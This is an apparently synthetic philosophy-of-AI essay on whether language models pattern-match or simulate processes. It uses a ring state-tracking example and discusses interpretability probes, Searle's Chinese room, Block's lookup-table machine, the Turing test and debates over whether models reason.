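# Pattern Matching or Simulation in Language Models, and Whether Operational Definitions Can Settle It

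## What are pattern matching and simulation supposed to be?

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and the best of them now match or beat people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how they do it. Some hold that a model which adds two numbers correctly, or keeps up with a game of chess, carries out a process with recognisable stages, much as a person with pencil and paper does. They describe this process as an algorithm, reasoning or simulation. Others hold that the model reproduces regularities in the text people produced when they added and played chess, and that nothing inside it should be called adding or playing. This view is usually called "pattern matching".

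The disagreement matters in practice because a system that carries out a process should handle cases unlike those in its training, while one that relies on familiar regularities may fail on them without warning. But more evidence alone may not settle it, because "pattern matching" and "simulation" each have several meanings, and people arguing about the same model often have different ones in mind.

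### How a language model works

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up, applies one more simple operation and passes on the result. The weights hold what the network has learned, and they normally stay the same from one use to the next. The numbers the units produce are called activations, and they change with every input.

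Training sets the network's weights, starting with a long stage called pretraining. Software cuts an internet-sized collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to the network in stretches. The network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did follow. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a model given "To be or not to" should put most of its probability on "be". To write text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer string.

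Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, human rankings of its answers and, more recently, problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then revises that list using information from earlier tokens. Attention heads move this information between tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can carry information about "class" to "it". Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and one may specialise in matching verbs to subjects while another links pronouns to nouns.

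Researchers have two main tools for finding out what the activations contain and what they do. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity off the activations. For example, researchers might train a probe to predict where the white queen stands while a model processes the record of a chess game. If the probe succeeds on games it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information. But a network can contain information it doesn't use, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. The second tool, an intervention, tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers overwrite some activations, often with values from a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes to match. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations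 made the model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

### The training objective and the trained system

A language model trained to predict tokens may still be able to add or reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a model only predicts tokens and therefore can do neither. They argue that people who draw this inference make two mistakes. They overlook later training, which optimises the network for things other than continuing a web page. They also assume that the objective that shaped a system completely describes what the system does. A network could produce the token after "37 + 48 =" by recalling the sum, by estimating or by adding, and the objective rewards the right token in every case.

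In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly compares the mistake of dismissing language models as mere pattern matching to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water". That description is true but leaves out why the river drains the land as it does. Kelly borrows the vision theorist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it and the hardware that runs the procedure. On this account, "pattern matching" is a fair name for the problem but reveals almost nothing about the procedure.

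The argument removes one reason for the deflationary view but doesn't establish the opposite, because training leaves open which procedure the model learns, and that procedure could still be crude. Millière and Buckner accept that mathematical results about transformers can rule out some computations before anyone trains a model, and that the training text often explains an ability after the fact. If the text includes thousands of chess transcripts, for example, it isn't surprising that the model produces plausible chess moves. For most abilities, however, someone has to study the trained network to find out how it produces them.

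### From stored answers to abstract patterns

In its simplest form, pattern matching means looking up the input in a store and returning the answer saved with it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations this way, by searching an enormous database of possible exchanges. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that does not appear in their training data.

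An n-gram model, a standard kind of language model before neural networks, does more than store whole answers. It records how often each word followed each short run of words, usually five at most. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) gives the example of "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". These sentences are alike but have no word in common, so an n-gram model's counts for one don't help it predict the other. A neural network can represent "cats" and "dogs" with similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one carries over to the other.

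Critics of current models usually mean something less crude than either of these. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses the term for retrieving responses from training based on surface features, as opposed to reasoning flexibly. If someone changed one decisive detail in a well-known riddle, a system that worked this way would still give the well-known answer. Other sceptics speak of interpolation, meaning that models do well on inputs close to many training examples and fail on inputs that are not. This depends heavily on what "close" means. The sentences about Anna and Lily share few words but are similar in grammar and rough meaning. If the measure of closeness is abstract enough, almost any success counts as interpolation.

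Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, use the term in its most abstract sense. They replaced most of the content words in ordinary passages with nonsense strings, kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as -ed, and asked models to translate the result into English. One passage came from a sports report published on the day of the test, so it could not have been in the model's training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", almost the original wording. It also got both football teams wrong and turned a player's years of mediocrity into "steady growth". These examples are illustrations, and the full experiment is still to come, but a table of stored sentences could not have produced these translations.

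To explain the result, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who holds that a language consists of patterns at every level of generality. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed pattern. "Jog ___ memory" has a slot that accepts "her" but not "envelope's", and the pattern behind "Lisa bought Mary a book" consists entirely of slots. They conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

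If a frame made only of slots is a pattern, then so is the schoolbook procedure for adding columns and carrying, and a system that follows the procedure is matching patterns too. Every competent system matches patterns in this broad sense, so calling one a "mere" pattern matcher doesn't distinguish it from the others. The dispute needs a narrower definition. Chang, Park and colleagues propose a formal one in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, and experiments can test its boundary.

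### The stochastic parrot

The meaning of "stochastic parrot", the most famous phrase for the deflationary view, varies just as much. ("Stochastic" means random.) *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of ever larger models and their training text, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued mainly that text gives a model only the forms of language, so any meaning its output seems to have comes from readers, who habitually imagine an author with intentions behind any text. They were writing about GPT-3 and its predecessors, before ChatGPT existed.

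People soon began using the phrase "stochastic parrot" for claims beyond the original argument. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes at least seven of them. Some are about how a model works, such as that it amounts to a table of transition probabilities between tokens, or that it lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning. Another is that its skill is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar input. Others concern its place in society, such as that a model does not take part in the practice of giving reasons because nobody can hold it to account for its statements. Studies of a network's activations are relevant to the claim about transition tables but hardly to the one about accountability, and a critic who loses the argument over one claim can switch to another while using the same phrase. The essay is less convincing where it reads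 the original definition as a description of a transition table, since Bender and colleagues contrast transformers with n-gram models.

In *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, Cohn-Gordon argues that the slogan is trivially true in that each word of the output depends probabilistically on the words before it, but false if it implies that the model can answer only questions it has seen.

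Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, returned to the phrase in a March 2026 post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to a note about the post, added later to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, Mitchell distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that contain them and does not count those systems as stochastic parrots. She still defends the phrase as a guard against people's tendency to see a human being in the machine.

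### Storms, characters and inner processes

"Simulation" is ambiguous in a different way, because its meanings do not lie on one scale. When meteorologists simulate a storm, they write down equations for pressure, temperature and wind, and a computer works out the state of the air minute by minute. Durán (2018), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, finds two traditions in how scientists have understood simulation. One emphasizes implementing a mathematical model on a computer, and the other emphasizes the simulation's capacity to represent its target. In both, people decide in advance which number stands for which feature of the storm. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet, and the philosopher John Searle built an argument about computers and minds on this difference between a simulation and the real thing.

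A chatbot that plays a character simulates in another sense. Bender and colleagues describe how researchers got GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Saying that the model simulated such a person means, at a minimum, that its text reads as if such a person had written it. This claim is about the output and leaves open how the network produced it.

In the sense that matters most for the dispute, a network simulates a process if its internal states both change in step with the stages of the process and drive the output. We can call this "functional simulation". A network whose activations track a chess position would not qualify if its next move depended on something else. Researchers use probes to test whether the states track the process, and interventions to test whether the output depends on them. Meteorologists decide in advance what each variable in a weather simulation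 stands for, but nobody has done this for a network's activations, so researchers have to discover the correspondence and can be wrong about it.

### A token on a ring of five squares

In a simple example, five squares numbered 0 to 4 form a ring, and a token starts on square 0. R moves the token one square forward and L moves it one square back, so R takes it from square 4 to square 0. The task is to read a string of these instructions and name the final square. Researchers give language models very similar problems. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), includes some in which a variable repeatedly increases by a set amount and wraps round at a maximum.

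For the string RRRLRRRR, the token visits squares 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1, so the right answer is 1. Here are three devices that give that answer.

The lookup table has an entry for every string of up to ten instructions. There are two strings of length one, four of length two and so on up to 1,024 of length ten, which makes 2,046 entries. The device finds the entry for RRRLRRRR and reads off "1". Nothing in the device corresponds at any point to the token being on square 3 or square 4.

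The step tracker has ten transition rules, one for each combination of a square and an instruction ("on square 4, R leads to 0"). It stores the current square and updates it after each instruction, so its internal state goes through the same eight positions as the token.

The block adder first adds neighbouring instructions in pairs. The pairs RR, RL, RR and RR give net shifts of +2, 0, +2 and +2. It then adds neighbouring results to get +2 for the first four instructions and +4 for the last four, adds those to get +6, and subtracts a full lap of five to get 1. This takes three rounds of addition instead of eight moves. The adder obtains the net shifts of the first one, two, four and eight instructions, and since the token started on 0, these give its positions after those steps. It never computes the positions after steps 3, 5, 6 or 7.

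All three devices answer correctly on every string of up to ten instructions. Which of them simulate the walk?

The step tracker surely simulates the walk. Most people would say that the table does not, because somebody had to work out 2,046 walks to fill it in. The process took place earlier and elsewhere, and the table stores only its results. On the deflationary view, the same is true of language models.

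The block adder is hard to classify. It uses the real structure of the walk, in which shifts add up and five of them make a lap, and it works for strings of any length, but it skips half of the token's positions. Another device could skip every position before the last. The order of the instructions doesn't affect the final square on a ring, so the device could count the Rs, subtract the number of Ls, divide by five and keep the remainder. These devices follow the target process if it is the addition of shifts, but not if it is a token moving from square to square, and a correct answer doesn't show which process was meant.

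The awkward case matters because real transformers can fall into it. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states by merging blocks in this way, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also found that small transformers learn such shortcuts in ordinary training. Li and colleagues trained models to follow a set of objects through a series of reshufflings, where order does matter, and found block-merging but no sign of step-by-step simulation. The models had to report the arrangement after every reshuffling, but they computed each arrangement by merging blocks rather than by updating the previous one.

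"Simulate" also has a technical meaning in this research. Liu and colleagues say that a function simulates such a system if it gives the correct state after every step, for every input of a given length. This definition concerns only outputs, so a table that stored whole walks would satisfy it. They acknowledge this, and set such solutions aside because of their size. For strings of up to twenty instructions, the ring table would need 2,097,150 entries, while the step tracker would still need ten rules. That is a good engineering reason to prefer the tracker, but it is less clear whether it is also a reason to say that the tracker simulates and the table does not.

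### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished between performance, what a system does on a given test, and competence, what it is able to do. The three devices perform identically on strings of up to ten instructions, but their competence differs. If an eleventh instruction is added, the table has no entry for the string, while the step tracker and the block adder still work.

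Performance can understate or overstate competence. A step tracker with a broken display would fail every test even if it tracked perfectly. A language model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Its training data may have contained the test questions, or a shallow regularity may happen to produce the right answer. A model that made every verb agree with the nearest noun would correctly continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is", and only a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet" would expose the error. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, and recommend both carefully controlled behavioural experiments and causal studies of the network's internals.

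This leaves two questions. The first is where the line falls between reproducing the results of a process and carrying it out. In the ring example, the extreme cases are easy to classify but the block adder is disputed, and a large model may well contain a mix of tables, rules and shortcuts. The second is whether a test could draw the line and make the philosophy unnecessary. We could stipulate that a device simulates the walk if it is right on strings of a hundred instructions, or if a simple probe can read the token's position after each step from its internal states. These are operational definitions, which define a concept by the procedure for detecting it. The block adder passes the first test but fails the second, so someone has to choose between them, and it is not obvious that anyone could justify the choice without first saying what simulation is.

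## When is simulating a process the same as carrying it out?

The best-known argument that simulating a mental process falls short of having it concerns a man who cannot read Chinese. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, brains, and programs*, in response to some researchers' claims about programs such as those of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a restaurant customer orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle accepts such programs as tools for studying the mind, but rejects "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and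 that the program explains how people understand it.

### The Chinese room

In the thought experiment, Searle is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. Then they pass in a third batch, with more rules for which symbols to hand back in response to others. Searle doesn't know it, but the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program. They also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers as any English speaker would. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones.

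Searle understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones, even though he does everything with the Chinese stories that a computer running the program would do. He argues that if running the program doesn't give him an understanding of Chinese, it doesn't give a computer one either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he later put the general argument in three premises. First, programs are purely formal, in that they work on the shapes of symbols and not on their meanings. Second, minds have contents, so a thought can be about hamburgers. Third, and this is the premise the room supports, formal operations on symbols are not themselves such contents and are not enough to produce them. He concludes that no program is enough, by itself, for a mind.

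Searle argues that a person could follow any program's method without understanding. This differs from the complaint about pattern matching because, he stresses, it does not depend on two machines giving the same answers by different methods. In the ring example, someone could apply the step tracker's ten rules without knowing that they concern a token, squares or a ring, so the argument counts against the step tracker as much as against the lookup table. If Searle is right, showing that a language model follows exactly the right procedure would not show that it understands anything.

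Defenders of strong AI often reply that Searle is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected, in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, that this ignores the difference between levels. A person can enjoy a pizza although no part of the person does, and a system could likewise understand Chinese although none of its parts does. Searle replied that he accepts the difference between levels, but that the system, like the man, has no way to attach meaning to the symbols.

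Neither side can independently check whether the system understands Chinese. Searle accuses his critics of assuming that it does, since their only grounds are its program and its answers. He denies it because he finds no understanding of Chinese in himself, but his critics don't accept that he would find it if it were there.

### Storms and sums

Searle thinks that strong AI owes part of its appeal to a confusion of simulation with duplication. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. A computer can simulate something with only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other, but to duplicate it, a machine needs the causal powers that produce the real thing. In the case of understanding, we know of these powers only in brains. Searle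 allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and compares this to asking whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

The storm example shows that a simulation can lack a property of the thing it simulates, but not that every simulation does. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, agrees with Searle that a simulation need not share the properties of its target, but accuses him of wrongly inferring that a target lacks a property because its simulation does. Some critics had imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and pointed out that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But the man is simulating the network,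 so we can't infer from his failure to understand Chinese whether the network understands it.

For some processes, a simulation does seem to be the real thing. In Hofstadter's (1981) *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Pat, a biology student, insists that nothing inside a computer can be a storm. Sandy, a philosophy student, asks whether a computer's calculations are then fake too. Pat admits that the answers are right, but doubts that a cash register is calculating when its gears mesh. Sandy replies with an argument borrowed from Dennett. If a cash register can't calculate because it only spins its gears, then it can't spin its gears either, because it only follows the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, people can't calculate, because they only fire neurons. And if calculating required everything a schoolchild goes through while doing sums, a program that "genuinely" calculated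 would have to make careless mistakes and doodle on its paper.

Dennett's letter gives another example. A computer that runs an oil refinery doesn't simulate controlling the refinery, because the valves really open and close.

### What decides which kind a process is

Sandy's explanation is that thinking is an abstract pattern. It occurs in billions of physically different brains, so it doesn't depend on any particular brain and might also occur in another medium. But hurricanes share an abstract pattern too, and Sandy wavers over whether a simulation of every atom in a hurricane would be a hurricane.

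The philosopher David Chalmers suggests a more exact criterion, that a simulation of something can be the real thing when being that thing is an "organizational invariant", a property that depends only on how a system is functionally organised. Being a storm isn't such a property, since a storm needs moving air and water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the harder case of artificial hearts, which could be simulations of hearts or hearts made of other materials. An artificial heart pumps blood and a computer model of a heart does not, so the relevant organisation must include the heart's connections to something outside it.

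Adding looks like the clearest case in which simulating a process is the same as carrying it out. If a computer simulates a clerk who adds up a bill, it produces the right total, which the customer can pay, and it is hard to say what a real sum would have that this one lacks. Even so, Fred Dretske held that adding machines don't literally add, and that people add by using them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Searle is less strict, and credits his desk adding machine with "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", meaning that its states are not about anything. When a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2", he writes, it has no idea that "4" means 4. Most of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish between producing the right numeral, which a cash register does,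 and thinking about numbers, which raises the question of understanding.

Chess is defined by its rules, not by wooden pieces, and people have long played it by post. Two programs that exchange legal moves until one is checkmated have therefore played a game of chess. But suppose a program finds its move by searching millions of positions, and a grandmaster finds the same move after considering a handful. The program has made a real chess move, but it has not reproduced how the grandmaster chose it. This makes it a poor simulation of the grandmaster's thinking, but does not make it worse at chess.

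Whether a simulation of pain is itself pain depends on what pain is. An identity theorist might hold that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, in which case a program that only simulates the firing is not in pain. A functionalist might hold that pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage, seems to be located in a part of the body, and is unpleasant enough to avoid. On this view the material doesn't matter, but the causal connections do, and a program with no body lacks some of them. Other philosophers object that the functional role leaves out how pain feels, since two people could have states with the same role but different experiences. Chalmers disagrees, and asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic circuits that do the same job. He finds it implausible that the person's experience would disappear along the way.

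The question is no easier for understanding. On some theories, a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states in the same system, so a state might mean "kiwi" partly because of its links to "bird" and "flightless". The right program could supply these connections. On other theories, meaning depends on causal connections to actual kiwis. A computer might get these from a camera and a robot body, but not from a program alone. Searle rejects both routes to understanding. He argues that if the camera's signals reached the man in the room as more Chinese symbols, the man would not know that they came from a camera. Chalmers's criterion clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but to apply it we must already know whether understanding depends only on organisation, and how much of the world that organisation includes.

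### Can imitated reasoning be reasoning?

Much human reasoning takes place in words, which language models also produce. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that imitating the process of reasoning can be a way of reasoning. They focus on "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can test an approach, find an error and try again. Kempt and Lavie accept that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier models, but they think it no longer fits because a reasoning model, unlike a parrot, gains information from its own output.

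Some researchers define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information using one's own intellectual capacity. They hold that it can be "purely behavioral", so understanding helps but isn't required. They argue largely from how people reason. Children learn to reason by copying others before they grasp any principles, and adults use shortcuts they couldn't justify. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so it seems odd to require machines to.

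Kempt and Lavie concede that the models lack common sense and grounding, meaning experience of the world that their words describe. They also concede that unsuitable inputs easily cause errors, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. For these reasons they call the models' reasoning brittle and "fundamentally different" from ours. Better training can reduce brittleness, but even a model that never made a mistake could lack grounding. That lack counts against the thesis only if reasoning requires grounding, which Kempt and Lavie deny. They disagree here with the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who hold that a reasoner needs causal beliefs about what can and can't happen, and that a system that only relates inputs to outputs has none.

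A purely behavioural definition of reasoning is too broad. It would count Ned Block's conversation machine as reasoning, even though the machine only looks up its replies. The phrase "by one's own intellectual capacity" might exclude the machine, but then we need to know how a system gets its answers, not just how it behaves.

Kempt and Lavie could make a better argument, since they also describe a process in which each written step is an input to the next. A researcher could test for that process by changing one step and letting the model continue. Suppose a model is given the string RRRLRRRR from the ring example and writes the positions 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1. The researcher then changes the sixth position from 4 to 2. If the model is working from its written steps, it should continue with 3 and then answer 4. If it still answers 1, it is getting the answer some other way.

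A model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the steps' logical validity had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and in which models sometimes did better after training on nonsensical steps. Kempt and Lavie mention an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning. The model needed one or the other to solve the task, so the extra tokens helped, but the text did not record how. Kempt and Lavie also consider the possibility that written steps put a hidden process of symbol manipulation into words. They don't rule this out, but find it implausible for many of the problems that models already solve.

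Some philosophers think reasoning requires much more than behaviour. Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition" requires reasoners to take their premises to support their conclusion. If the thought of rain merely triggers the thought of wet streets, the thinker has not inferred that the streets are wet. On this account, a reasoner must hold beliefs and change them for reasons. Millière and Buckner point out that if language models have no beliefs, then they don't reason, however good their answers are. Critics find the condition too demanding because it seems to rule out unconscious inference and animal reasoning. It may also lead to a regress like the one Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker may need another inference to use that belief.

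Less demanding accounts require a certain kind of procedure. Nicholas Shea contrasts transitions that depend on particular contents with procedures that work the same way for any content. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has a disposition tied to those words, whereas the rule that derives "q" from "if p then q" and "p" works for any p and q. For inference, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require that the representations have a sentence-like structure and that the rule be a logical one that tends to preserve truth. Buckner requires less than they do, allowing practical inferences that compare cases by similarity or use something like a mental map, as an animal without language might.

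A language model reasons in Buckner's sense only if general procedures that respond to structure, rather than memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, guide its internal states. Millière and Buckner judge the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on demanding accounts such as Boghossian's, but they find increasingly suggestive evidence that these models can meet less demanding standards in principle, if not always in practice. People can therefore disagree about whether a model reasons because they look at different things: its beliefs, its procedures or its written output.

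### Levels of description

David Marr's distinction between three levels of analysis helps to sort out these answers. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the reason for solving it, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level covers the hardware. Marr used the example of a cash register, which adds prices because addition is the right way to work out a bill. It might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it might use binary numbers, and either procedure could be carried out with gears or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so we can know what the register computes without knowing how.

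A process can have more than one true description at the same level. When a language model answers "37 + 48 =" with "85", it predicts the next token, as Kelly describes it, and it also gives the sum of two numbers. Both descriptions are true at the computational level.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction while asking when a computer program explains human thought. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Searle makes the underlying point in his reply to Dennett in The New York Review of Books, noting that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance on quite different principles. Weak equivalence is enough for someone who only wants the answers, but psychologists also want to know how people reach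 them. They therefore check, for example, whether the problems that take people longer also take the program more steps.

Strong equivalence depends on which operations we treat as basic. Suppose two programs calculate the area of a room by multiplying its length by its width. One has multiplication built in, and the other multiplies by repeated addition. They follow the same algorithm if we count multiplication as a single step, but different algorithms if we break it down into the operations each program uses to carry it out.

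In the ring example, whether the three devices carry out the same process when they receive RRRLRRRR also depends on how the process is defined. If the process is getting from the instructions to the final square, all three carry it out. If it is going through a series of eight positions, only the step tracker does. If it is going through the token's positions after one, two, four and eight instructions, the step tracker and the block adder both do, since each goes through 1, 2, 2 and 1, but the lookup table does not.

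A second step tracker could add or subtract one, wrapping round at five, instead of using transition rules. It would go through the same eight positions as the original. The two trackers carry out the same process if a move counts as one basic step, but different processes if we look at how each one makes a move. The original makes each move by looking up one of ten stored rules, so for a single move it is a lookup table. Over a whole string, it follows a procedure that works at any length, including lengths nobody considered when writing the rules.

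We therefore can't say whether two processes are the same until we choose the level and detail of the description. After that, the answer is a matter of fact. If the description includes all eight positions, the block adder does not carry out the same process, because it does not go through them. The best level can also depend on our purpose. Someone who wants to know what a device will do with an eleventh instruction needs to know its algorithm and can usually ignore what it is made of.

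### Three views about the level that matters for minds

Functionalists choose the causal organisation of a system's internal states. They hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it causes in turn. Their main reason is that creatures with very different bodies seem able to share the same kinds of mental state. In a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle quotes Hofstadter and Dennett's description of the mind as "an abstract sort of thing" that does not depend on any particular physical embodiment. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so they can agree with Searle that passing a conversational test doesn't prove that a machine has a mind. Their difficulty is deciding how much detail to include, because few machines will ever qualify if the organisation must match that of individual neurons, but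 a great many might if a loose network of beliefs and goals is enough.

Searle's own view is biological naturalism, which gives the central role to the biology of the brain. He compares mental states to the liquidity of water. Liquidity is a real feature of the water as a whole, although no single molecule is liquid, and the behaviour of the molecules causes it. In the same way, he holds, neurons cause thirst and understanding, which are real features of the brain as a whole. He doesn't think that programs could play this role, because he thinks that we can describe almost anything as running one. There is a level of description at which a stomach processes information, and nobody concludes that it understands anything. (Hilary Putnam and Chalmers have disputed what it takes for a physical system to run a computation.)

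In his letter, Dennett asks what the brain's special causal powers could be. If they are physical, they should have effects that other people can detect, yet Searle allows that a machine without them could control a body exactly as a brain does. Searle sees nothing absurd in this, since different causes can produce the same behaviour. But he doesn't identify the biological properties that produce understanding, so we can't use his view to check whether a new kind of machine has them.

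Interpretationists look for a pattern in what a system does. In Dennett's version, calling something a believer means that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. On this view, no deeper kind of meaning lies behind the prediction, in people or in machines. Millière and Buckner describe a particularly strong version that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend for language models. Cappelen and Dever argue that we are usually justified when we say, as we ordinarily do, that a chatbot has answered our question. Because answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, they conclude that we are justified in attributing those to the chatbot as well.

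Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations of behaviour, since their principles are wider and deeper and can in theory be more precise. An interpretationist can answer that chemistry would miss what different systems have in common. A step tracker made of gears is physically very different from one made of transistors, but we can predict the answers of both by describing them as keeping track of the token. That description works just as well for the lookup table, as long as the string has no more than ten instructions.

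## Can behaviour alone tell the two apart?

Someone who sees only a device's answers can still detect the ring table by trying a string of eleven instructions. But this doesn't mean that a long enough series of well-chosen questions would show what every machine is doing, including a language model.

The best-known test of this kind comes from the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought it absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use the words, and replaced it with a question about a game. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said the new question was not the same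 as the old one but "near enough for our present purposes". McDermott adds that Turing treated passing as sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, since a program could act intelligently without being able to converse.

Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, according to Millière and Buckner. But the result depends on the judges, who may be too generous. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series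 of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this standard but, he argues, has no intelligence at all.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block imagines a huge team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's remarks are all sensible. A machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine can reply sensibly for an hour whatever the person types, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

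Block's reason is that the programmers thought of every clever reply and stored it before the conversation began. He compares the machine to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The brilliant moves are no evidence that the person copying them is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He holds that some kinds of processing, such as plain lookup, are not enough, but accepts that Martians who think quite differently from us could be intelligent.

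McDermott disputes the verdict on the machine. He thinks we can't rule out that a program could reproduce the workings of a human mind. If one could, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table of its replies, so nobody would need to write the conversations by hand. The table would be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original.

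We could fill the ring table in the same way, by running the step tracker on all 2,046 strings. No person would have to work out any of the walks, so the table would not just reflect somebody's intelligence. But the step tracker, not the table, would have carried out the walks. So even if McDermott is right that such a table might be intelligent, the ring table does not simulate the walk in the functional sense.

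### How big would the table have to be?

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. In the ring example, a table for all strings of up to n instructions needs 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries. For a hundred instructions, that is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. If a single carbon atom could hold each entry, the table would weigh about 50 tonnes. For two hundred instructions, it would weigh over 30,000 times as much as the sun.

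Conversation has far more possibilities. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's test takes a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, many more than there are particles in the universe.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it, even if the machine's table would be too large to exist.

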